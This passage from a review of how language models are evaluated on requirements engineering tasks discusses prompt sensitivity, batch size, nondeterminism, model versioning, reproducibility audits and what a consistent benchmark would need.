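|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.765 |
| 8 | 0.831 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| 32 | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.893 |
| 64 | 0.800 | 0.737 | 0.892 |

The DeepSeek model ranks last of the three models by 12 points when given one requirement at a time, but first by nearly nine points when given 32 at a time. The three are level when given eight at a time. Batch size had much less effect on how well the models found functional aspects.

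Larger batches made the DeepSeek model apply the quality label more often. Averaged over four datasets, its recall rose from 0.33 with single requirements to 0.60 with batches of 64. Its specificity, the share of requirements without a quality aspect that it correctly left unlabelled, fell from 0.98 to 0.73. One possible reason is that processing many requirements together makes it easier to identify those that mention a quality. Van Can and colleagues recommend using separate validation data to choose the batch size whenever the model or dataset changes.

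### Definitions and the form of the answer

A prompt can define the labels or leave the model to interpret them. Since experts disagree about what "non-functional" means, a definition can change which answer is correct. But it doesn't always help. When Alhoshan and colleagues added a definition, average precision on the two-class tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.41 with the phrase "is about" and from 0.56 to 0.39 with "belongs to".

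In *BT-APE*, Zadenoori and colleagues had a model improve the definitions. It received the current definitions and examples of requirements that a model using them had classified correctly or wrongly. It then looked for patterns, such as words that consistently led to a correct answer, and rewrote the definitions. This can make a vague definition clearer, but it can also fit the definition to one group of annotators' habits, so the higher score may not carry over to another company's requirements.

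A program then has to find the label in the model's answer. A careless search for "functional" also matches "non-functional". A model that reasons before answering may mention both labels several times, so the program needs a rule for deciding which one is final.

Some of the strangest scores may come from the step in which a program reads the model's answers. In Binkhonain and Alfayaz's experiment, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.17 on the security task when the prompt gave it a role and three examples. Random guessing would score about 0.49. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the same model scored 0.85. A model that couldn't recognise security requirements should do about as well as guessing, so the program probably misread or couldn't read many of Llama's answers to the first prompt.

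Researchers also differ in how they handle unusable answers. Van Can and colleagues sent a follow-up prompt asking for the right format and corrected a few remaining errors by hand. They dropped Mistral from the study because its answers still didn't fit the template. Other researchers count such answers as wrong, which can give the same model a score of zero. That is reasonable if the output goes straight into another program, but the score then combines the model's ability to do the task with its ability to follow the format. A better output format might quickly fix the second problem.

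### Does background knowledge help?

*Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification* (Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi, 2026) tested the effect of giving models more information about the system they are working on. It used requirements from ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. GPT-5.4, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had to rewrite 98 requirements in a strict template, splitting them into single actions where necessary. The reference answers contained 146 requirements, 53 about error handling and 93 about communication between processes.

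The researchers ran 138 experiments. Some prompts contained only instructions and the template. Others added passages from the standard, parts of a domain model, or between two and ten worked examples. The overall score combines correct splitting (20%), the right choice of template (40%) and the right content in its slots (40%). The table gives GPT-5.4's average score for each kind of prompt, with the range in brackets:

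| Added to the prompt | Settings tried | Error handling | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Passages from the standard | 10 | 0.68 (0.63–0.72) | 0.64 (0.61–0.66) |
| Domain model | 5 | 0.68 (0.64–0.74) | 0.64 (0.61–0.67) |
| Examples | 5 | 0.72 (0.70–0.75) | 0.80 (0.75–0.83) |

On average, background knowledge didn't help GPT-5.4. Darif and colleagues report small gains because they compare the best setting of each kind with the single prompt that had no additions, and ten attempts are more likely to produce a good result than one. Examples helped a little with error handling and a lot with communication. Adding background knowledge to the examples made the results slightly worse.

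The scoring may explain part of the benefit of examples. A program compared each slot with the reference answer and marked "error" as wrong if the reference said "detected error". GPT-5.4 also lost marks for using the passive voice. For each requirement, the researchers chose the most similar other requirements as examples, which show the wording that the program accepts. GPT-5.4 may therefore have learned the style of the reference answers as well as how to do the task. That is useful to a company that wants a uniform style, but some of the answers marked wrong without examples may have differed from the reference only in wording.

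Mistral's overall scores with the entire domain model were 0.00 on error handling and 0.14 on communication, largely because its output was in the wrong format.

### The same prompt for every model, or the best one for each?

When the prompt matters this much, researchers can reasonably compare models either by giving them all the same prompt or by looking for the best prompt for each.

Giving every model the same prompt shows what happens when a team replaces one model with another and changes nothing else. It takes little effort, is easy to repeat and leaves researchers little room to favour one model. But the prompt may suit one model better, especially if the researchers developed it while testing that model. On the PROMISE sample used by van Can and colleagues, a comparison with one requirement per prompt would suggest that the DeepSeek model is much worse than the other two at finding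 quality aspects. When each model gets its best batch size, the three are effectively tied, with scores of 0.889 for Llama, 0.887 for Gemma and 0.893 for DeepSeek.

Finding the best prompt for each model shows what a team could achieve if it chose a model and then worked on the prompt. For a fair comparison, every model needs the same number of attempts at a prompt and the same labelled requirements to try them on. Even then, twenty attempts with a frontier model may cost far more than twenty with a small one, and someone who knows a model well will get more from each attempt than a beginner.

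Luck also inflates the best of many scores. Suppose a model is really 80% accurate with each of 16 prompts, and researchers test every prompt on 63 requirements. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 16 scores would be about 89% on average. In practice the errors overlap because every prompt is tested on the same requirements, so the exaggeration is smaller, but it disappears only if researchers test the chosen prompt on new requirements. The best score also doesn't show how hard it was to find. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 both reached 0.89 on the functional/non-functional task, but their averages over the 16 prompts were 0.62 and 0.80.

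The second kind of comparison is more useful to a company that can tune its prompt, provided the test requirements are new. If a tool's users write their own prompts, a model that does fairly well with any reasonable prompt is the safer choice.

### Reporting a range over several prompts

Researchers can show how much a result depends on the prompt by fixing several reasonable prompts in advance and reporting the average, lowest and highest scores. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), for example, used ten minimal prompts and ten that named the task and the possible labels. For requirements, *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) provides 9,000 variants of a prompt for a two-class task, with results from five open models. Few studies need that many, but researchers can use such a collection to check whether a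 prompt is unusually good or bad.

Comparing models prompt by prompt shows differences that their score ranges don't. On the functional/non-functional task, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored from 0.65 to 0.92 and GPT-4 Turbo from 0.52 to 0.88. These ranges overlap, but Gemini scored higher with all 16 prompts. Claude 3 Haiku beat or tied with GPT-4 Turbo on seven of the eight prompts that didn't ask for reasoning and lost on all eight that did. All 16 prompts were tested on the same 63 requirements, though, so those requirements may have happened to suit Gemini.

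An average over prompts also depends on which prompts it includes. Half of the 16 prompts asked for reasoning, which is the main reason Claude 3 Haiku's average is so low. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how far an assertive claim in a prompt sways a model, found effects of 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points with three families of wording. It reports an average of 30.4, with an interval from 20.7 to 42.0 that reflects variation in both questions and wordings, and warns that three families are too few to predict the effect of other wordings. In a separate test on text in Twi, a Ghanaian language, one paraphrase reduced how often Qwen3-8B chose the suggested answer from 70.8% to 4.2%.

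Repeating the same prompt doesn't show how much its wording affects the result. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked different sets of genes from the same data when the prompt's wording changed slightly, even though each wording gave very stable results from run to run.

### Do frontier models still depend on the prompt?

Some recent models are almost unaffected by wording on some tasks. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered between 98.6% and 98.8% of 1,037 questions from a law school admission test, whether it had no additional prompt, an expert role or a strict output format. Claude Opus 4's scores varied just as little. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to help, but the prompt had no significant effect on any of the other six models either, some of which were small. One small model seemed sensitive to the prompt at first,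 but the effect disappeared on the larger set of questions, which is a good reason to be cautious about prompt effects measured on a few dozen requirements.

Writing tasks show a similar trend. *Beyond Poetry* (2026), which tested models on a classical form of Arabic prose, found that examples helped GPT-4o most, while the newer GPT-5.4-mini was fairly stable across prompts. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that newer models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but that the requested output format, the order of a conversation or the available tools can still affect their output.

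In several studies, the prompt still has a large effect on requirements tasks. Adding examples to the prompt improved GPT-5.4's results by up to 19 points on the avionics requirements about communication. The prompt also made a large difference to GPT-5 in the code-tracing experiments by Banerjee and colleagues, and to a model of the same generation in the simulated interviews. In Study II, however, GPT-5.5's gains from chain-of-thought prompting were too small to be sure of.

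The difference probably depends on what the prompt adds. An exam question already contains everything needed to answer it, so giving the model an expert role adds no information. A requirements task often leaves out something that only the team or the annotators know, such as how they define "non-functional", which wording they expect, or whether a missed link is worse than a false alarm. Even a very capable model has to guess these things unless the prompt supplies them. An easy way to test this explanation would be to give a frontier model several paraphrases of one complete prompt, then remove the definitions and examples. No one seems to have published such a test on requirements with the frontier models of late 2026.

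## Does the same experiment give the same result twice?

A model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, which matters to anyone relying on a published score. Researchers can check such a score in several ways.

Repeating a run means sending the same input to the same model with the same settings. Reproducing a study means that other people get its results using its original code, data and prompts. Replicating it means that they build their own version or test the finding on new data or models, as Dalpiaz and colleagues did when they rebuilt an older classifier and tested it on seven other datasets. Definitions of these terms vary between fields. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, point out that rerunning a study on a commercial model doesn't fit well as either reproduction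 or replication, because the provider may have changed the model since.

Passing one of these checks doesn't mean passing the others. A program that labels every requirement "functional" gives the same answers each time but is useless for telling functional requirements from non-functional ones.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output

Even at temperature zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, the same input often produces different text because of the way computers add numbers.

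A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Suppose it keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real models use more digits, so the differences are tiny, but generating each token requires a huge number of additions.

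On a provider's server, the order of these additions can depend on other customers' requests. The server processes several requests together in a batch to save time, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics processors divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore produce different text alone and in a batch, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). A paper from the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025) on a software blog, argues that the main cause of these differences is the changing load on the server. Another common explanation is that the order depends on which part of the processor happens to finish first, but the paper argues that this is not the main cause.

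Usually the rounding makes no difference, because one token is much more probable than the rest. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a change in the last digit can reverse their order. For a requirement that a system back up customer data every two hours, "functional" and "non-functional" could easily be that close. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text can then diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes. If the model reasons before it answers, one changed word early on may lead to a different argument and a different label.

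Some models, such as GPT-5, don't let users choose a temperature (Cunha and Macedo, 2025, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*).

### Changes that users can't see

A name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to several versions over time. Researchers can ask for a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, and OpenAI promises that it "won't make changes that impact the outputs" of dated versions. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test that promise but couldn't, because too few studies had recorded the exact version. Providers also retire models. One study that Angermeir and colleagues tried to reproduce had run most of its experiments on code-davinci-002, which is no longer available, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat those experiments.

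The prompt can change without the user's knowledge too. Many providers add a system prompt, text that the model receives before the user's message, and it often contains the current date. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with every date in 2024 and changed nothing else. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points and reached 6. On maths problems, the gap reached 14 points. No date was better for all models or all tests.

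These gaps are between the best and worst days of a whole year, so two ordinary days would differ much less. For Llama 3.1 8B on a general-knowledge test, the standard deviation between dates was about half a point. The largest gaps also come from a maths test that seems to have used about 132 problems, since nearly all the published differences are multiples of 1/132. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than batch size, numerical precision or the type of graphics card, but they compared these factors on one model, and the date's effect was only slightly larger.

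Their more useful finding for requirements work is that the date tended to change answers with lower probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% on questions where the date made no difference, and 42% where it did. Borderline requirements are therefore most likely to get a new label on another day, though nobody seems to have tested the date effect on requirements.

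The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 twice a day for seven consecutive days in December 2025. Each day's two scores were always identical, but over the week, scores on a set of 198 difficult science questions varied by up to four percentage points, or about eight questions. In Study II, Dąbrowski and colleagues used the providers' own interfaces, where they probably couldn't see or remove such additions to the prompt.

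### What a local model does and doesn't fix

Running an open model on a local machine removes some of these problems. The model can't change or disappear as long as somebody keeps the files, and researchers can read the entire prompt and choose the batch size. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues held everything fixed, including the date, their open models returned identical text every time.

Researchers still have to look for hidden text, because the standard prompt templates of Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS insert the current date. Researchers also lose much of the advantage if they use an open model through a provider. Qwen3's own template contains no date, but the model could give the current date when the researchers used it through the service OpenRouter.

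Running a model locally doesn't guarantee that another laboratory will get the same output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size, and the results differed even though the most probable token was always chosen. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of the usual 16 nearly removed the variation, but it doubles the memory the model's parameters need. An 8-billion-parameter model would then need about 32 GB, far more than the 6 GB on the card used in Study I.

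Study I shows why the number of runs alone is weak evidence that a result is reproducible. Dąbrowski and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used one machine and a fixed random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They report the mean of three runs, which may well have been identical under these conditions. Identical runs would show that the same setup gives the same scores, but not how much the scores would change on another machine.

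### Stable averages and unstable answers

Few studies of requirements tasks report how much repeated runs differ. Cunha and Macedo report this for GPT-5 (the August 2025 version), which they asked to write Alloy tests for 43 requirements. Alloy is a formal language for describing the structure of a system. For each requirement, GPT-5 had to write three examples that satisfied it and three that violated it, and software checked whether the examples were correct.

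Three runs with the same prompt produced 247, 251 and 246 valid tests out of 258, or about 96% each time. (The 251 is calculated from the total of 30 invalid tests across the three runs.) The number of valid tests was the same in every run for 33 of the 43 requirements and changed for the other ten, although the tests themselves may have differed even where the number did not. This is good stability, but the results had little room to vary because nearly every test was valid.

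Repeating a run does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. One requirement was that "a professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took colleagues to mean any other professor, while the reference answer meant professors who teach a course together. This mistake occurred in all three runs and accounts for nine of the 30 invalid tests. Many students had read the sentence the same way as GPT-5, so the requirement may be more at fault than the model.

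*From Inductive to Deductive* (2025) measured how consistently GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral labelled requirements data for a library system and a smart home. It used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated runs agree perfectly. GPT-4 scored 0.93 and 0.92 on the two systems, and all the models scored above 0.85. These scores only measure how well each model's runs agree with each other, though the paper takes them as a sign that the labels closely match the work of human analysts.

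*An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) gives more detailed results for issue reports, which are similar to requirements. Six models classified each of 428 GitHub issues as a bug in the project itself, a bug caused by something outside it, or not a bug. Each model ran three times with each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.2. The share of correct answers did not differ significantly between runs, but the three runs gave the same label for only 89.5% of the issues on average, ranging from 81.5% to 97.2% across the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

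Average accuracy can stay about the same between runs even when individual answers change, because the changes largely cancel out. Suppose a model labels 500 requirements. It always gives the same answer for 400 of them, but the other 100 are borderline, and each time it has a 50% chance of labeling each one correctly. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of five, or one percentage point of accuracy, yet about 50 requirements get a different label between any two runs. Researchers who compare averages can ignore these changes, but they matter to a team that sends every "security" requirement to a specialist, because which requirements the specialist sees depends partly on the run.

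Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, found an even larger contrast on general-knowledge questions. They asked each question ten times and counted the answers as consistent if at least nine were the same. The models they tested are now old.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
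| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 0.590 | 0.004 | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 0.428 | 0.006 | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.645 | 0.002 | 79% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.002 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 0.805 | 0.001 | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.826 | 0.001 | 96% |

Llama 3 8B's accuracy barely changed from run to run, yet it answered only about half of the questions consistently. Some of this inconsistency comes from deliberate randomness, because the lowest temperature in the study was 0.3, and consistency would probably be higher at zero. Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models, but they tested only three larger ones. Training also matters, since the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B was far more consistent than the other version of the same size.

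Consistent answers can still be wrong. On a third of the questions, DeepSeek 7B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times out of ten.

### What a majority vote of three does

Many researchers deal with variation by running the model three times and keeping the most common label. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, the vote on a two-way choice is right with probability

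p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three runs are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For p = 0.7, these are 0.343 and 0.441, so the vote is right 78% of the time. A reader who sees a score of 0.78 might expect the same from a single run, but would get 0.70. The higher score takes three times as many runs, and it doesn't show how often they disagreed.

Voting lowers accuracy on items that the model usually gets wrong. If a single run is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35% of the time.

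The gain from 70% to 78% is also close to the best case, because it assumes that the model has the same chance of getting each requirement right. If a model always gets 70% of the requirements right and the other 30% wrong, voting changes nothing. If it always gets half of them right and a fifth wrong, and is right two times out of three on the rest, a single run still scores 70% on average, but the vote scores only 72%.

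The issue reports were closer to these last two cases. At least two of the three runs agreed on nearly every issue, and all three agreed on about 90%. When the runs split two to one, only one differs from the vote, so on average a single run differed from the vote on about 3.5% of issues. Voting therefore can't have raised or lowered accuracy by more than that. Gupta and colleagues also report the mean and spread of the single runs, so readers can check this.

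The F1 scores in Zadenoori and colleagues' comparison of small and large models also come from a vote across three runs. If the small models were less consistent, as they were in the general-knowledge test, voting may have changed their scores more than those of the large models. The two groups differ by only 1.6 points, so even a small effect could affect the comparison.

Repeated runs may be more useful for finding doubtful answers than for correcting them by majority vote. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3 8B was right on 81% of the questions it answered consistently, compared with 59% overall. In the study of issue reports, runs disagreed most on bugs with an outside cause, which were also the class that models most often got wrong. A team could accept the labels on which three runs agree and give the rest to a person. This would catch many borderline requirements, but not a misreading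 that every run repeats, like the one about colleagues.

### An attempt to reproduce 18 studies

Angermeir and colleagues tested whether published results stay the same when someone else runs the experiment. They collected 85 papers on language models from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. The code ran for only five of the 18, even after repairs.

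The researchers ran each of the five up to 30 times or until the cost reached $500. They counted an original value as reproducible if it fell within the middle 95% of their own results, which they estimated with the Bayesian bootstrap.

| Task of the original study | Runs | Original values within the new range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | 15 | None | Not reproduced |
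| Summarising code | 30 | None | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns for text | 30 | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws in code | 30 | About two-thirds | Partly reproduced |
| Extracting structure from log files | 30 | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

Some differences were large. The original study of code translation reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, compared with 46% to 55% in the new runs. In the summarising study, the proposed method had beaten a simpler one, but in the new runs it did worse for two of the three programming languages tested. So even a conclusion about which method is better may not hold for a different model version.

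How much a result varied also depended on the metric. In one setting of the security study, accuracy stayed between 50% and 54% over 30 runs, while precision ranged from 50% to 82%. The model probably flagged few pieces of code in that setting, since the maximum precision, 82.35%, matches 14 correct flags out of 17. With so few flags, two or three different answers would change precision a lot.

These failures show that a reader who follows the published materials a year later may get quite different results. The original numbers may still have been right when published. Several of the papers or their code didn't specify the exact model version, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one, and they deliberately didn't ask the original authors for help.

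The reasons most studies couldn't be reproduced also have little to do with language models. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use. Eight didn't name the model. Among the 18 that looked complete, the most common obstacles were missing files and unspecified versions of other software. Retired models, which blocked all or part of at least four studies, were the only obstacle specific to commercial language models.

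None of the five studies that ran concerns requirements, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 85 do, so the result is indirect evidence about requirements research, though the same models and practices are common there. Cost is a poor excuse for not repeating at least small experiments. Thirty runs cost about $30 to $40 in four of the five studies, and each of Cunha and Macedo's three repeated runs with GPT-5 cost less than $4.

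### An audit of 640 papers

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, covered far more papers but didn't rerun any experiments. They took 394 papers from an earlier review and added 246 from three top conferences in 2024 and 2025. They then checked each paper and its online materials for seven kinds of problem that could stop somebody from reproducing it:

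| Problem | Share of 640 papers |
|---|---|
| Restricted access or unclear licence | 35.9% |
| Code missing, incomplete or impossible to run | 35.5% |
| Versions of models, data or software not specified | 32.2% |
| Computing environment not described | 21.1% |
| Model details missing, such as prompts or settings | 9.2% |
| Data missing or poorly described | 8.0% |
| Instructions missing or unclear | 3.6% |
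| None of these | 13.3% |

The share of papers with code problems fell from 44% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while unspecified versions and access problems became more common. Siddiq and colleagues link this rise to the growing use of commercial models. Their definition of an access problem includes the use of such models, so part of the rise reflects the choice of model rather than careless reporting. The mix of papers also changed, since the most recent ones come almost entirely from the three top conferences.

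The 9.2% figure for missing model details is probably too low. The definition includes missing prompts, and elsewhere the paper says that 199 papers, or 31%, didn't give their exact prompts. The share of papers without any problem may therefore be smaller than 13.3%.

Many conferences award badges to papers whose materials reviewers have checked, but the badges are a weak guarantee. Half of the 34 papers with badges from 2025 had versioning problems. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the materials with a "reusable" badge didn't meet the badge's requirements a year later.

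Siddiq and colleagues don't report results for requirements engineering separately, but their tables show one case, because only one paper from 2020 has a badge. That paper presents NoRBERT, a well-known requirements classifier built on BERT. The paper's materials had been judged both available and reusable, yet the audit found problems with its code and its description of the computing environment.

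## What would a consistent benchmark for requirements tasks need?

Two 2025 papers report different F1 scores for DeepSeek-V3 on separating functional from non-functional requirements in PROMISE. *The Few-shot Dilemma* reports 0.95, using a weighted average over the whole dataset and prompts that included similar PROMISE requirements. Binkhonain and Alfayaz report scores from 0.57 to 0.89, using a macro average over about 63 requirements and prompts with randomly chosen examples or none. Neither result is wrong, but they can't be combined into one estimate of the model's performance because the methods differ.

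A consistent benchmark needs to have everyone use the same tasks, data, scoring rules and procedure. Without one, models are hard to compare, especially across several tasks.

### The best model for each task

Dąbrowski and colleagues sum up their evaluation in a table that names the best model and prompt for each of their five tasks. The version below adds the models that took part:

| Task | Models tested | Named as best | Best prompt | Performance |
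|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying NFR types | Five small | Gemma 2 | Chain-of-thought | Moderate |
| Classifying request types | Five small | Llama 3 | Few-shot | High |
| Writing specifications | Five small | Llama 3 and Mistral | Chain-of-thought and few-shot | Moderate |
| Finding traceability links | Two frontier | GPT-5.5 | Chain-of-thought | High |
| Explaining links | Two frontier | GPT-5.5 | Chain-of-thought | Moderate to high |

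The design made it impossible to find a single model that was consistently the best across all five tasks, because no model was scored on more than three of them. GPT-5.5 might have been the best at all five if it had been tested on each. Across the seven models and five tasks, the two studies scored only 19 of the 35 possible combinations.

The claim can therefore rest only on comparisons within each study. Among the small models, Llama 3 was best at request types and joint best at specifications. The only evidence that different small models suit different tasks is that Gemma 2 scored 0.55 on NFR types against Llama 3's 0.53, a gap that could easily be chance.

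The table's last row doesn't match the other study's published ratings, in which GPT-5.5 with chain-of-thought prompting was not the best at explaining either kind of link. For goals, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher with the same prompt (4.27 against 4.21). For issues, GPT-5.5's 4.11 was the lowest of the four ratings. DeepSeek-R1 with chain-of-thought prompting has the highest average over both kinds of link. Naming it in the last row would support the claim better, since each frontier model would then perform best on one task, though by small margins.

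The performance column has no common scale either. It labels both an F1 of 0.74 and a Precision@5 of 0.91 as "high". The text rates the results for finding links as moderate to high and the explanations as high-quality, but the table reverses these ratings.

Dąbrowski and colleagues ask readers not to treat the table as a ranking and call for common datasets and protocols. Their advice to choose a model for the task is sensible, but their data hardly test it. Running the two frontier models on the app reviews, which are short, would fill six of the 16 empty combinations. The other ten would need small models with longer context windows.

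### Nine parts and the failures they prevent

A task definition fixes the question, the permitted answers and the text given to the model. "Does this requirement have a quality aspect?" is a better question than "Functional or non-functional?", because many requirements are both. The definition also has to include a rule for counting unreadable answers, because studies that count them differently can't be compared. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* recommends isolating the ability being studied where possible and sorting a model's errors into types.

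The data need to be split into three portions. Researchers develop their prompts on the first, anyone can use the second as a public test, and the organisers keep the third as a private one. If the two tests are equally hard and a model does much better on the public one, it has probably seen the items in training, or somebody has tuned the prompt on them. Each project's requirements should stay in a single portion, so that a trained classifier can't score higher by having learned that project's vocabulary. Organisers can also put a canary string, a unique random marker, in every public file. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on those files.

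Several people should label each item, and the benchmark should keep every label as well as the majority label. With only one label per item, a model can score well by guessing one annotator's habits. The *Guidelines* describe a way to reach consistent labels. Two or three experts label a small batch together and write down their decision rules, then label further batches separately and discuss the differences. Once Krippendorff's alpha has stayed at a target such as 0.8 for two or three batches, one person may continue alone. The standard that the *Guidelines* cite is to discard data with an alpha below 0.667. This threshold is too strict for tasks such as finding ambiguous sentences, where training annotators to agree would remove the differences in interpretation that the tool should detect.

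A consistent benchmark needs a policy on prompts so that its rankings don't hold for only one prompt wording. It could report each model's range of scores over a few fixed prompts and run a separate competition for prompts tuned on the development data. The policy also has to cover batch size, which can change the ranking.

Repeated runs guard against a lucky result. Dąbrowski and colleagues ran each combination in Study II only once, saying they wanted to evaluate practical capability rather than variability. But a single run can't show whether a model usually does that well. Researchers can add runs until the average stabilizes. A test with thousands of short items needs fewer runs than one with nine long chats.

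The measures should reflect how serious each kind of mistake is. Since that varies, the easiest approach is to publish the counts of correct findings, misses and false alarms. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, the best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the flaws experts had identified in requirements, and raised false alarms in 11% of the cases without a flaw. Suppose a review involves 100 judgements, 20 of them about real flaws. The model would find about nine flaws, miss 11 and raise nine false alarms, for an F1 of 0.49. A tool that found all 20 flaws but raised 42 false alarms would have the same F1, though few teams would use the two tools in the same way.

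A benchmark should include simple baselines, such as a program that always answers "yes", so that readers can see whether a model does better than a trivial method. For classification, the baselines should also include a keyword search and a small trained classifier. An open model is also useful because other researchers can save its weights and run it again years later.

Confidence intervals that allow for related items, and paired tests of two models, keep readers from treating a small lead as a real difference.

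Finally, a consistent benchmark needs to record exact model versions so that results from different systems aren't reported under the same name. Study II describes its models as the latest publicly available versions of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, but that description refers to different versions after the next update. A useful record includes the dated version, the settings and the day of the run.

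### Rules for reporting

The *Guidelines* grew out of a 2024 meeting of researchers in Barcelona. Twenty-two researchers wrote them, and the latest revision is from June 2026. They distinguish what a study must do from what it should do. These are the main points for a study that benchmarks models:

| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Report the version, chosen settings and date | Report default settings and explain the choice of model |
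| Prompts | Publish all prompts and explain the choice of examples | Describe how the prompts developed |
| New test data | Disclose sources and collection dates | Hold back some items and add canary strings |
| Measures | Justify each one and discuss its validity | Define what the test measures and analyse errors |
| Runs and statistics | No fixed demand | Repeat runs, justify their number and use suitable tests |
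| Baselines | No fixed demand | Include an open model and a method without a language model |

Most of the "musts" concern disclosure. A study could meet them all with one prompt, one run and no baseline if it said so and discussed the consequences. This is reasonable for rules that also have to fit interview studies and new tools, but a benchmark needs to be stricter and turn most of the right-hand column into fixed procedure. Current practice falls far short of that. According to a survey that the guidelines cite, 64% of 572 code benchmarks relied on single runs without controlling for randomness, and 82.5% did not address contamination.

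The guidelines barely cover requirements in particular. Abualhaija and colleagues fill part of that gap with an "ID card" for research on processing requirements text. They had tried to replicate two earlier tools but couldn't do so exactly, mainly because the papers left out implementation details. The card has 47 questions on seven topics, from the requirements task to the evaluation. Ten of the questions concern the annotators, including what context they saw, whether anyone took steps against fatigue, and how they settled conflicts. A reader could learn a lot from the answers about how the film-site requirement with both a function and a time limit got its label.

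The researchers filled in cards for 46 papers, and for 15 of these the original authors also filled in their own. Most of these authors thought the card would help with replication, but opinions on its ease of use were mixed. One pointed out that replication needs more detail, but that adding it takes longer and could defeat the purpose.

The card is out of date in one respect, because it has no questions about the prompt, the dated model version or the number of runs. Adding questions about these and about how unreadable answers were treated would make it a good companion to the guidelines, which cover models thoroughly but annotators more generally.

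Shared catalogues help researchers find data. Motger and colleagues offer theirs as a searchable website and in machine-readable form, and *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering* (Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues, 2026) provides a search tool for benchmarks across software engineering. A catalogue doesn't make results comparable, though, because researchers can still use the same data in different ways.

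### Benchmarks that cover several tasks

*SELU* (Peña and Herbold, 2025) comes closest to a multi-task benchmark for classifying requirements, though its scope is broader. It collects 22 tasks that involve understanding text in software engineering. At least five concern requirements: recognising functional aspects, quality aspects and security requirements, sorting app reviews, and filling in missing verbs in specifications. Every task has a fixed split of 80% training and 20% test data, and the examples for prompts come only from the training data. Each task also has baselines from two older machine-learning methods. Peña and Herbold compare pairs of models with a Bayesian test on the results from all the tasks, instead of averaging scores.

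SELU therefore has several of the nine parts. Its results are a useful corrective to studies that only prompt models, because fine-tuned open models did best, ahead of the two commercial models that received prompts. But the test data are small. The security task has 510 requirements, which leaves about 102 for testing, so an accuracy of 0.85 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The data are also split by item rather than by project. Peña and Herbold left out tasks such as detecting ambiguity, mainly because the public datasets were too small, and excluded writing tasks altogether.

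Tang and colleagues present their 50 specifications as the first benchmark that runs from a project description to a finished document, and argue that earlier datasets test only isolated steps. An end-to-end test is closer to what a company wants. It can't replace tests of the individual steps, because if the final document lacks a requirement, the score doesn't show whether the interviewing agent failed to ask or the writing agent left out the answer.

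*SLR-Eval* better accounts for the fact that good specifications can differ. Its 58 tasks come from seven open-source projects, including Linux, Python and React. For each task, three models from different companies read the original proposal and the experts' discussion of it, and extract yes-or-no criteria. Another model merges the lists, people check the criteria, and each one receives a weight from 1 to 3. A specification can therefore meet the criteria without matching a reference text's wording. However, the criteria depend on what the experts discussed, so a good point that nobody raised adds nothing to the score.

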